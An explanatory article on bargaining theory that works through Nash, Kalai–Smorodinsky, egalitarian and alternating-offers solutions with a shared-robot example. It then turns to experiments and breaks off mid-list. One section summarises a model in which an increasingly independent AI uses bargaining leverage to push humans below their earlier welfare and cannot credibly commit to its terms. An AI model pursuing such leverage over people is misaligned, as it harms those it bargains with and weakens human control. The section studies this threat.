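# Bargaining over shared decisions among agents with conflicting values

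## What is being bargained over when agents share a decision?

A bargaining problem arises when two or more agents can all gain from a joint decision but want different decisions. Examples include two firms planning a joint venture and a couple choosing a city to live in. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave such problems their standard mathematical form. Roth's *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977) describes a two-player problem as the set of all utility pairs the players could reach by agreement, together with one point in that set, the status quo.

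The same problem comes up when several parties share a machine that will make decisions for them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) calls these parties principals, and they may be individuals, companies or states. The shared agent may be a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI system. Joint owners of a machine clearly share control of it. The users of one AI model share control more loosely, since the model has to serve all of them even though they never negotiated. Some theorists extend the idea to a single mind whose parts want different things, but it isn't clear that a part of a mind can walk away from a deal or that it has preferences of its own.

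Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot and have to divide its working time. Alice gets a fraction x and has utility x. Bob gets the remaining 1−x and has utility √(1−x). If they fail to agree, the robot stands idle and both get utility 0. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, uses the same numbers for two people dividing a pie.

### What the utility numbers mean

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences over those outcomes and over gambles between them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to build one. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, we find the gamble between best and worst that the agent likes exactly as much as having that outcome for certain. The utility of the in-between outcome is the gamble's probability of yielding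 the best outcome.

For Bob, the best outcome is all of the robot's time and the worst is none of it. Suppose he is indifferent between getting a quarter of the time for certain and tossing a coin for all or nothing. Then a quarter of the time has utility 0.5 for him, which is √0.25. Alice would need half the time for certain to give up the same coin toss. The square root therefore represents Bob's dislike of risk, not how much he enjoys having a robot.

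The construction works only for agents whose preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Such an agent can rank any two gambles (completeness), and if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity). Adding the same chance of a third prospect to two gambles never changes which one the agent prefers (independence). If it ranks B between A and C, then some gamble that yields either A or C is better than B and another is worse (continuity). The utility of a gamble is then the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

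But the choice of 1 and 0 for the endpoints was arbitrary. As Nash pointed out, if u is a utility function for some agent, then so is au + b, for any positive a. Bob's preferences are equally well represented by √(1−x), 2√(1−x), or 2√(1−x) + 7, since all three imply the same choices.

Within one person, differences in utility still have a clear meaning. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the test: moving from A to A′ is a bigger gain for someone than moving from B to B′ if that person prefers a coin toss between A′ and B to a coin toss between B′ and A. No such test works across two people, because the gambles Alice and Bob each accept cannot show whose gain is larger. Harsanyi's example of a comparison between people is deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He thought people make such judgements all the time, though fallibly, by estimating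 what someone with a given temperament and history would get out of a given situation. Others, most influentially the economist Lionel Robbins, thought these comparisons meaningless. Whoever is right, comparing utilities between people requires an assumption beyond their preferences, and Harsanyi agreed that nobody can add different people's utilities without first putting them in the same units.

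### Reaching the frontier and choosing a point on it

The feasible set contains every combination of utilities the parties could reach by a joint decision. In the robot example, each division of the time gives a pair of utilities. An even split gives Alice 0.5 and Bob about 0.71. If Alice gets three quarters of the time, her utility is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.5. The robot can also waste time, so the feasible set includes every point below the curve these pairs form.

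The parties can also randomise. If the robot could serve only one owner, with no splitting, the only useful decisions would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). A coin toss between them would give each party an expected utility of 0.5, and other odds would give the other points on the straight line between the two. Theorists therefore usually assume that the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. When Alice and Bob can divide the time, they gain nothing by gambling. For example, an even split is worth as much to Alice as the coin toss and more to Bob.

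The disagreement point, or fallback, is the pair of utilities the parties get without an agreement. Neither will accept a deal that gives them less. Here the fallback is (0, 0), so no division leaves anyone worse off than having no agreement. If Bob could instead borrow a neighbour's robot for a quarter of the time, his fallback would be 0.5, and he would refuse any deal that gave Alice more than three quarters. Garrido-Merchán remarks that designers of multi-agent learning systems have to specify this fallback but usually leave it implicit.

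A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. The Pareto frontier is the set of utility pairs that such policies produce. If Alice and Bob each get 40 per cent of the robot's time and it idles for the remaining fifth, their utilities are 0.4 and about 0.63. Splitting the idle fifth equally would raise these to 0.5 and 0.71, so neither has a reason to object.

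Once no time is left idle, one party can gain only if the other loses. Moving from an even split to three quarters for Alice gives her another 0.25, but Bob loses about 0.21, so he has a reason to object. Every division that leaves no time idle is Pareto-optimal, including the one in which Alice gets everything. The negotiation therefore involves two different problems. From any wasteful arrangement, some move to the frontier benefits everyone, but the parties' interests conflict over which point on the frontier to pick.

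The second problem can keep the agents from solving the first. Alice would rather have the robot for 80 per cent of the time, with the rest wasted, than split all of the time evenly with Bob. If she and Bob both hold out for more, the robot may sit idle even though they can both see dozens of better deals.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) gives the classic account of what a robot would have to be like to serve both owners without waste. Its theorem concerns judgements about the welfare of a society, but it also applies to any agent that acts for several principals.

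Greaves states Harsanyi's theorem precisely in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Suppose that each individual's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking all obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it ranks at least as high overall, and strictly higher if it is strictly better for someone. Then there are utility functions for the individuals such that the overall ranking follows the sum of their expected utilities. If the utility functions are already fixed, the overall ranking follows a weighted sum, with a positive weight for each person. Harsanyi's original version used a weaker form of the second assumption, and he noted that he needed one more postulate to guarantee that nobody's weight is negative.

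It is not obvious why the answer should be a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that makes it less mysterious. Ann and Bob are going to receive fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both of them like bananas best and coconuts least. Compare two coin tosses:

- In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts.
- In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

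In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Since neither of them cares which toss takes place, the overall ranking must treat the two as equally good. If two coconuts have a value of zero, the first toss is worth half the value of "apple and strawberry", and the second is worth half the value of "apple and coconut" plus half the value of "coconut and strawberry". So the value of pleasing both people equals the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. When Bob gets a coconut regardless, the overall ranking must follow Ann's preferences, so the value of pleasing Ann is a fixed multiple of her own utility. That multiple is her weight, and Bob's weight is found in the same way.

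Peter Diamond objected to the premises, arguing that the axioms suit an individual better than they suit a judgement about fairness. If Alice and Bob both want a robot that can't be divided, and their weighted utilities for it are equal, a robot that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer tossing a coin to giving itself to Alice. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. People also dispute whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities built from gambles need not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" never had a precise enough quantitative meaning for the objection to succeed. Two owners of a robot can largely ignore this dispute, since they can treat the weights as the terms of a deal rather than as a moral measurement.

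### The geometry behind the weights

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a complete ranking of gambles. Critch and Russell prove a related result about single policies, which they call the Polytope Lemma: every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. They assume that the agent can mix policies by choosing one at random at the start and sticking to it, which makes the feasible set convex. Through any point on the frontier of a convex set, one can draw a straight line with the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights, and no feasible point has a higher weighted sum than the one the line touches.

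Without mixing, a Pareto-optimal option may not maximise any weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Suppose the only options were (1, 0), (0, 1) and a compromise worth 0.4 to each party. The compromise would be Pareto-optimal, but giving everything to a party with at least half the total weight would always produce a higher sum. If the parties could also toss a coin between the extremes, each would expect 0.5, so the compromise would no longer be Pareto-optimal.

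The converse of the lemma is that whatever maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, which is true if both weights are positive but can fail if one is zero. A robot that gave Bob no weight would have no reason to let him have hours that Alice had no use for, so it might waste them.

When the principals share the same beliefs, they can have the robot maximize a fixed weighted sum of their utility functions. Critch and Russell's main result is that fixed weights no longer suffice when the principals have different beliefs.

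In the robot example, the robot chooses a given x between 0 and 1 when Bob's weight is 2√(1−x) times Alice's. That ratio is about 1.41 for an even split and exactly 1 for x = 0.75. Each point on the frontier therefore has its own weights, so bargaining over the weights is the same as bargaining over the point. The lemma doesn't narrow the choice, nor does it imply that Alice and Bob will want the same weights next time. If they insist on splitting the time evenly whatever the job, the implied weights will change whenever their utility functions do. An agent that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, by contrast, keeps one set of weights for every decision.

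### Equal weights are not neutral

One simple way to settle the matter is to give both parties' utilities equal weight. The robot then maximises x + √(1−x), where x is Alice's share of the time. Increasing x raises Alice's utility at a rate of 1 and lowers Bob's at a rate of 1/(2√(1−x)). The two rates are equal when √(1−x) = 0.5, so Alice gets x = 0.75.

Doubling Bob's utility numbers does not change his preferences. But the robot now maximises x + 2√(1−x), which is highest at x = 0, so Bob gets all the time and Alice gets none.

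| Alice's share x | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Sum | Sum with Bob's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.12 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | **1.25** | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling Bob's numbers leaves the same divisions of time Pareto-optimal, and halving his weight would bring the robot back to 0.75. Adding a constant to Bob's numbers would not change the robot's choice, since it raises every sum by the same amount. The choice does depend on the units, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone has chosen the units.

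One rule could be that everyone's scale runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The original numbers already fit that rule, so it would give Alice three quarters. But the result depends on which outcomes count. Suppose we also counted a prize that the robot can't provide, which Alice doesn't care about and Bob values twice as much as having the robot full-time. Fitting the prize on Bob's scale would halve all his other numbers. Alice's share would then rise to about 0.94, and Bob would lose most of his robot time.

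Harsanyi thought that anyone who satisfies his conditions must act *as if* they compared people's utilities, even if they lack the facts to do so objectively. Philosophers still disagree about whether the theorem presupposes such comparisons, implies them, or does neither. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it does neither, which seems right, because the weights convert each person's units into the units of the overall ranking, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that conversion is fair. On any of these readings, someone still has to set the weights, and Alice and Bob would each prefer different ones.

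### Prediction and recommendation

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point from the feasible set, given the fallback. The best-known rule, Nash's, picks the point with the largest product of the parties' gains over the fallback. An economist may use such a rule to predict what Alice and Bob will agree on if left to negotiate. An arbitrator, or an engineer who has to program the robot before the owners have agreed on anything, may instead use it to recommend an outcome.

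Nash's work can be read as a standard for how a bargain should be settled or as a forecast of how it will be. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to derive a solution. One starts from axioms about the properties a solution should have and deduces that only one rule satisfies them all. The other models the negotiation move by move, as a game in which each player looks after their own interests. The axioms read most naturally as standards for an arbitrator and the model as a forecast, but the axioms can also be read as a description of how rational bargainers behave. Garrido-Merchán treats the solution concepts of cooperative game theory as normative claims about how parties should divide a surplus.

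Different evidence counts against each use. If experimenters found that people in Alice and Bob's position nearly always split the time evenly, that would be evidence against any rule that predicts something else, but an arbitrator could still think that the rule gives the better answer. Conversely, a rule might predict perfectly that Bob will give up most of his time if Alice threatens to smash the robot, but that accuracy would be no reason for an engineer to build it in.

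## Which agreement do the main bargaining solutions pick?

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash derived his solution from axioms about idealised bargainers who are highly rational and equally skilled, and who each know exactly what the other wants.

### Nash's four axioms

Let S be the feasible set, d = (d₁, d₂) the fallback, and f(S, d) the pair of utilities that a rule picks. In modern form, Nash's axioms are:

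- Pareto optimality: the parties never settle on a point if both could do better. If u and v are both in S, with v₁ > u₁ and v₂ > u₂, then f(S, d) is not u.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility. If (b, a) is in S whenever (a, b) is, and d₁ = d₂, then f₁ = f₂.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or unit of someone's utility function doesn't change the agreement. If we replace each uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive, then fᵢ becomes aᵢfᵢ + bᵢ.
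- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference. If S is part of a larger set T with the same fallback, and f(T, d) is in S, then f(S, d) = f(T, d).

Nash numbered only three of these as assumptions. Scale invariance followed because he left the units of each utility function open. He defended independence by imagining two people who would pick a certain bargain from a large set. They should be willing to agree beforehand to rule out some of the other options, as long as that bargain stays available. They would then face a smaller set and should still pick the same bargain.

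The only rule that satisfies all four axioms picks the point with the largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). For Alice and Bob, whose fallback is zero, the product is x√(1−x). A small increase in x raises Alice's utility at a proportional rate of 1/x and lowers Bob's at a proportional rate of 1/(2(1−x)). The product is largest when the two rates are equal, which happens at x = 2/3. Alice's utility is then 0.667 and Bob's is 0.577. Their product is 0.385, compared with 0.354 for an even split.

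Bob gets only a third of the time because he dislikes risk. If his utility were 1−x, the problem would be symmetric and they would split the time evenly, so he has a reason to hide his dislike of risk.

### Why the axioms force this answer

With the fallback at (0, 0), let G be the feasible point whose coordinates have the largest product. There is only one such point. If two points tied for the largest product, the point halfway between them would have a larger one, and it would be feasible because the feasible set is convex.

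Next, scale invariance lets us choose new units that put G at (1, 1). For the robot, this means multiplying Alice's numbers by 1.5 and Bob's by 1.73. G still has the largest product, because the change multiplies every product by the same constant.

In the new units, no feasible point has a sum above 2. Suppose that some point (a, b) did. The parties could then agree on a lottery with a small chance ε of (a, b) and otherwise (1, 1). The product of their expected utilities would be

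(1 + ε(a−1))(1 + ε(b−1)) = 1 + ε(a+b−2) + ε²(a−1)(b−1).

If a + b is greater than 2 and ε is small enough, this is more than 1. But G has the largest product, which is 1.

The whole feasible set therefore lies on one side of the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. We can enclose the set in a square that has one side on that line and is symmetric about u₁ = u₂. If every point in the square were feasible, symmetry would require equal utilities, and Pareto optimality would then require (1, 1). The actual feasible set is a part of the square that contains (1, 1), so by independence its solution must also be (1, 1). In the original units, that point is G.

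The proof uses every axiom. Without symmetry, for example, the parties could maximise (u₁ − d₁)^p (u₂ − d₂)^(1−p), where p is the first party's "bargaining power". If Alice had two thirds of the bargaining power, she would get 80 per cent of the robot's time.

### The weights that bargaining supplies

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight a shared agent should put on each principal's utility. Nash's solution sets each party's weight to the inverse of their gain. Alice gains 0.667 and Bob gains 0.577, so their weights are 1.5 and 1.73. A robot that maximises 1.5x + 1.73√(1−x) chooses x = 2/3, the same division that maximises the product of their gains.

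This works because maximising a product means comparing proportional changes. Giving Alice slightly more time raises the product only if her utility rises by a larger percentage than Bob's falls. Dividing each person's change in utility by their gain makes the same comparison. It also keeps the robot's choice from depending on the units, because doubling Bob's numbers doubles his gain and halves his weight.

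In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have no money but can swap possessions. In the best bargain, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5, so their weights are 1/12 and 1/5. The ball goes to Jack, even though it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, because its weighted value is 1/5 for Jack and 2/12 for Bill. The same calculation accounts for who ends up with every other item, including the box that Bill keeps and the hat that Jack keeps.

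Nobody can calculate the weights without knowing the gains, so the weights don't make the agreement easier to find. They also depend on the feasible set and the fallback, so separate bargains can produce different weights. Alice and Bob would therefore do better to bargain once over everything the robot will do.

Suppose Alice and Bob bargain separately over cleaning and gardening, and Bob's weight is twice Alice's for cleaning but equal to hers for gardening. If Bob gave up a little utility on cleaning, Alice would gain about twice as much. She could then make up his loss in gardening time and still be better off.

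### Equal fractions and equal gains

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms, with monotonicity in place of independence, also leads to a unique solution. Monotonicity requires that Bob not end up with less if, for every utility level Alice might demand, the most that Bob can get alongside it rises or stays the same.

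Nash's solution can give someone less even when the available agreements have improved for them. Suppose a robot has one plan worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob, another worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and a compromise worth 0.75 to each. They can also choose between plans by lottery. Nash's solution picks the compromise. An upgrade then adds a plan worth 1 to Alice and 0.7 to Bob. Whatever payoff Alice demands, Bob can now get at least as much as before, but Nash's solution picks the new plan and Bob's payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.7.

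The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could get without pushing the other below the fallback, and makes that fraction as high as possible. In the upgrade example, both would go from 0.75 to about 0.77. In the original robot problem, each party's largest gain is 1, so the solution requires x = √(1−x). Alice gets 61.8 per cent of the time, and both utilities are 0.618.

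The main objection to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that it depends on extreme options that neither party expects to get. Suppose Alice's building bans robots at night, so she can use the robot at most two thirds of the time. Her largest possible gain falls to 0.667, and her Kalai–Smorodinsky share falls from 0.618 to 0.48, although 0.618 is still available. A defender can reply that the size of a concession depends on what a party could otherwise have had. Under Nash's solution, Alice would still get two thirds of the time after the ban, which is the most she could get, while Bob would get only 58 per cent of his maximum. It is not obvious that an arbitrator should ignore this difference.

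One reply in defence of Nash's solution draws on an older account of how people make concessions. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes how Harsanyi defended a principle that Zeuthen proposed in 1930. Suppose Alice demands three quarters of the time and Bob proposes an even split. Alice should prefer holding out to conceding as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 33 per cent, since a two-thirds chance of 0.75 is worth the same as a certain 0.5. Bob's limit is only 29 per cent, so he has less reason to hold out and gives way.

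The party who gives way is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains. The comparison involves only the two current proposals, so what else Alice might have asked for makes no difference. This is a good reason to accept independence when predicting a negotiation, but an arbitrator who wants to be fair has less reason to accept it.

The egalitarian solution gives both parties the largest possible equal gain. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* attributes it to Kalai (1977) and notes that it lacks scale invariance (also called independence of equivalent utility representations). In the robot problem, the egalitarian solution also gives Alice 0.618, but only because both scales happen to run from 0 to 1. If we double Bob's numbers, the condition becomes x = 2√(1−x), and Alice's share rises to 0.828.

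| Rule | Alice's share | If we double Bob's numbers | If Alice can use at most two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum, equal weights | 0.75 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Nash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Egalitarian | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Under the egalitarian solution, Bob loses more than half of his time if we double his numbers. If the numbers represent only his preferences, this loss makes no sense.

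The size of utility numbers may be meaningful, however. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes two views at the core of bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions treat the size of the numbers as meaningless, while the egalitarian solution treats it as something concrete, such as willingness to pay. If Alice and Bob measure their gains in dollars, doubling Bob's numbers means that he would pay twice as much. They can then equalise their gains in a common unit, but this assumes that a dollar matters equally to both of them.

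### Alternating offers

These axioms don't describe an actual negotiation, but Nash also modelled one. Both parties name their demands at the same time. Each gets what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and otherwise both get the fallback. Every division that leaves no time idle is then an equilibrium, so the model doesn't single out one agreement. For example, if Bob is going to demand 10 per cent, Alice can do no better than demand 90. Nash addressed this by making the parties slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Binmore and colleagues explain in their survey that any equilibrium in which the parties have some chance of agreeing then approaches Nash's solution as the uncertainty shrinks.

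Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, instead had the parties take turns making proposals. Alice proposes a division. If Bob accepts, the game ends. If he refuses, he makes a proposal in the next round, and Alice accepts or refuses. This can continue forever, but each party prefers to get the same share sooner. In the simplest version, each party's utility is their share multiplied by δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each round of delay.

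Parties can still sustain any division through stubbornness if we allow empty threats. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, explains why we shouldn't allow them. Suppose Bob plans to refuse anything below 60 per cent, and δ is 0.9. If Alice offers him 59 per cent, he would have to refuse and collect 60 per cent next round to follow his plan. That is worth only 54 per cent now, so he should take the offer. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such plans by requiring each party's strategy to be optimal from every point in the game, including points the parties never expect to reach.

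Only one division survives. Let δ_A and δ_B be Alice's and Bob's discount factors. Let m be the least that Alice gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when she proposes, and let M be the most that Bob gets when he proposes. Ray's proof goes as follows:

1. Bob will accept anything worth more to him than getting M a round later, so Alice can secure 1 − δ_B M. Hence m ≥ 1 − δ_B M.
2. Alice can refuse Bob's proposal and get at least m a round later, so Bob can't get more than 1 − δ_A m. Hence M ≤ 1 − δ_A m.
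3. Putting these together, m ≥ (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A δ_B).
4. The same argument, with "least" and "most" swapped, shows that the most Alice can get is no higher than this number.

So Alice's best and worst equilibrium outcomes are the same. If both discount factors are 0.9, she gets about 53 per cent, and the parties agree in the first round. The 3 percentage points above an even split come from going first, and this advantage disappears as the discount factors approach 1.

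For the robot, we also need to account for Bob's dislike of risk. Suppose neither party minds delay, but each refusal carries a 10 per cent chance that the negotiation collapses and the robot stands idle for good. Let x be Alice's share when she proposes and y her share when Bob proposes. Each party offers the other just enough that refusing isn't worth the risk, so √(1−x) = 0.9√(1−y) and y = 0.9x. This gives x = 0.701 and y = 0.631. If the risk of collapse is 1 per cent instead, x = 0.670 and y = 0.663. As the risk shrinks, both values approach two thirds, which is Alice's share in Nash's solution.

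This happens because the two proposals always have the same product of gains. When Bob proposes instead of Alice, her utility is multiplied by 0.9 and his is divided by 0.9. The two proposals therefore lie on opposite sides of the point with the largest product, and both approach it as the risk shrinks.

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved this convergence both when talks might break down and when the parties are impatient. The result gives Nash's solution much better support as a prediction, since the parties follow only their own interests and don't have to find the axioms appealing.

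But the prediction depends on how delay reduces each party's payoff. Rubinstein showed that if each party instead pays a fixed cost for every round and Alice proposes first, she gets everything if her cost is lower, however slightly. If Bob's cost is lower, she gets only an amount equal to his cost for one round. If the parties must divide a dollar into whole cents and their discount factor is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium.

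### Patience

In Rubinstein's game, a party gets a larger share by being more patient. If each round lasts a time τ, the discount factors can be written as e^(−ρ_A τ) and e^(−ρ_B τ), where a higher ρ means more impatience. For short rounds, 1 − e^(−ρτ) is roughly ρτ. When each party's utility equals its share, Alice's share, (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A δ_B), therefore approaches ρ_B/(ρ_A + ρ_B) as rounds get shorter. If Bob is twice as impatient as Alice, her share approaches two thirds.

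That is also what she gets when the parties are equally impatient and Bob's utility at time t is √(1−x) multiplied by e^(−ρt). Squaring this expression doesn't change how he ranks any two divisions at any two dates, but it describes him as having utility 1−x and being twice as impatient. Binmore and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into "bargaining power" in the time-based model. We can attribute the same agreement to Bob's impatience or to the shape of his utility function, depending on how we write his preferences.

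### A better fallback

Suppose Alice can borrow a neighbour's robot for 40 per cent of the time if she and Bob don't reach an agreement. Her fallback is now 0.4, so Nash's solution maximises (x − 0.4)√(1−x), which gives x = 0.8. Alice gets her fallback of 0.4 plus two thirds of the remaining 0.6. Her share rises from 0.667 to 0.8 even though she never uses the neighbour's robot.

She hasn't threatened Bob either, because she would borrow the robot for her own benefit, whereas a party that makes a threat chooses a fallback to hurt the other side. Her share also rises to 0.77 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 0.82 under the egalitarian solution. Theorists call this property disagreement point monotonicity. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (Rachmilevitch, 2010) uses it as one of the axioms that lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

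However, it matters when Alice can get the 0.4. If she can use the neighbour's robot while she and Bob are still negotiating, or if she would have it after a collapse that neither of them chose, then 0.4 is the right fallback. But if she can get the 0.4 only by leaving the negotiation for good, her share in the alternating-offers model stays at 0.667. She would already get that much by staying, so Bob has no reason to believe that she would leave for 0.4.

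An exit option makes a difference only if it is better than the bargain. If Alice could leave for 0.75, Bob would have to offer her 0.75, but no more. If 0.75 were instead her fallback during the dispute, she would get about 0.92.

Economists who model wage negotiations often ignore this distinction and use the workers' best alternative job as the fallback, according to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, who think the right fallback is what each side gets during a strike. But the distinction depends on details of the model. If a party can leave right after the other side refuses an offer, there are several equilibria, and in some of them the threat to leave is credible. Harsanyi and Selten used a somewhat different model and reached very different conclusions about exit options.

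### When the fallback grows with capability

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines a bargain between humans and AI systems in which one side's fallback improves because that side becomes more capable. Each population bargains as if it were one agent. They divide one unit of resources: humans get a share x and the AI systems get 1−x.

The AI turns its resources into κ(1−x) units of whatever it pursues, where κ is its capability. This requires humans to have a certain minimum share, which sustains their labour and infrastructure. If they have less, the AI's output falls to θκ(1−x), where θ ranges from 0 if the AI depends on humans completely to 1 if it doesn't need them at all.

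Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans and loses nothing in a conflict. Its fallback is then κθ. Making the AI ten times as capable raises both its fallback and its output under any agreement tenfold. It gains from a deal if κ(1−x) > κθ, which simplifies to x < 1−θ. The largest share x that humans can get therefore shrinks as the AI becomes more independent (as θ rises), but doesn't change with its capability κ.

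Mohseni also distinguishes a party's fallback from what it had before the two sides met. A bargainer never accepts less than its fallback, but if humans would lose land or energy when bargaining breaks down, their fallback is worse than life before AI. They could then voluntarily accept a Pareto-optimal agreement that leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed.

In Mohseni's illustrative example, humans need a third of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, so a deal can benefit both sides only if θ is below two thirds. At θ = 0.8, humans can get at most a fifth of the resources, which gives them a payoff of about 0.45, compared with 0.63 before. Even when a mutually beneficial deal exists, an AI with enough bargaining power can push humans below their earlier payoff.

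Humans also have leverage if they can impose losses on the AI when bargaining fails. Mohseni measures these losses relative to the AI's output, so a loss of fixed size matters less as the AI becomes more capable. Once the AI is fully independent, this leverage protects humans' earlier payoff only if the relative loss is greater than the share they need.

Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI gains independence and bargaining power as it becomes more capable, and that the losses humans can impose shrink relative to the AI's output. AI may continue to depend on humans if new tasks for them keep appearing. A breakdown in bargaining may not hurt humans if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from them.

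The choice of bargaining solution matters less than one might expect. The AI's output jumps when humans reach the minimum share, so the feasible set may not be convex, and in that case Nash's axioms don't single out the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Mohseni therefore compared three solutions at 512 combinations of parameters. Both sides ended up better off, without the AI caring about humans at all, in 36 per cent of cases under Nash's solution, 39 per cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 59 per cent under the egalitarian solution. Mohseni attributes the higher egalitarian figure to arbitrary units.

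The AI could also give humans' payoff some weight in its own utility. When the AI was nearly independent, the median weight needed for both sides to benefit was between 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1 under all three solutions. These figures depend on the parameter ranges and the units. As the AI's capability grows, the required weight approaches 1 only if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to what humans need.

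A changing fallback also makes agreements harder to keep. If the AI will be able to demand better terms next year, its promise to honour this year's terms may not be credible. Humans might then halt its development even though both sides would gain from continuing. Mohseni proves that if the AI could bind itself to a future division, humans would halt development only when halting is efficient.

### Three or more parties

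Nash's product rule extends to any number of parties, but it assumes that either everyone agrees or everyone gets the fallback. With three owners, two may be able to make a deal without the third. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each get a payoff equal to their share of the robot's time, and any two of them can take control. If all three split the time equally, Alice and Bob would both gain by excluding Carol and taking half each. Carol could then offer Bob 60 per cent and take the rest herself.

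Every division has this problem. Each pair can get 1 by working together, so a pair has no reason to break away only if its two shares total at least 1. The totals for the three pairs would then have to add up to at least 3. But that sum counts each person's share twice, and all the shares add up to 1, so it is only 2. The core, the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by itself, is therefore empty.

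In other cases the core exists but theorists disagree about whether it is the right answer. Binmore and colleagues discuss a seller with one item and two buyers, who value it at 2 and 1. In the core, the first buyer gets the item for a price between 1 and 2, and the second buyer gets nothing. The Shapley value instead gives each party the average value they add when the three join the group in random order. The seller gets about 1.17, the first buyer 0.67 and the second buyer 0.17. The second buyer's presence helps the seller get a higher price, but it is unclear why anyone would pay them for it.

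Equal treatment can also be wasteful. Suppose the robot can work for either Alice or Bob, and whichever of them gets it gains 1. Carol sells the robot electricity, so she gains 1 either way. A coin toss between Alice and Bob gives expected gains of 0.5 for Alice, 0.5 for Bob and 1 for Carol. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, applied literally, require equal gains here, so they would throw away half of Carol's gain without helping anyone, while Nash's solution would keep all of it.

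With three parties, alternating offers no longer pick a single division either. Ray shows that if the parties' strategies don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, they get nearly equal shares when δ is close to 1. Without that restriction, Shaked found that any division can be an equilibrium if δ is at least one half. Suppose everyone expects Carol to get everything, and Alice proposes something else. At least one of the other two gets no more than half under her proposal. If that person expects to get everything in the next round after refusing, refusing is worthwhile, because everything one round later is worth at least half now. This doesn't work with two parties, because Alice could offer the only responder enough to make refusing a mistake.

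Having more parties on one side can also destroy that side's leverage. Mohseni considers an AI that needs human help but can get it from any of several identical groups. Each group has a reason to offer its help for less than the others do, as long as it still gets more than its fallback. As a result, no group gets more than its fallback, however much the AI depends on the help. The groups could avoid this by bargaining as one, but they would then have to agree on how to divide what they got.

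## Do people and AI negotiators settle where the theory says?

To test a bargaining solution as a prediction, an experimenter has to know the bargainers' utility functions, which nobody can observe directly. Early experimenters got around this by assuming that utility was the same thing as money. Nydegger and Owen did so in the mid-1970s, in a study that Roth and Malouf (1982) describe in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*. Thirty pairs of students sat at a table and bargained once, ten pairs under each of three sets of rules:

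- Ten pairs divided a dollar and got nothing if they failed to agree. All ten split it evenly.
- Another ten did the same, except that one player could get no more than 60 cents. All ten still split it evenly.
- The last ten divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. All ten gave the first player 40 chips and the second player 20, so both ended up with 40 cents.

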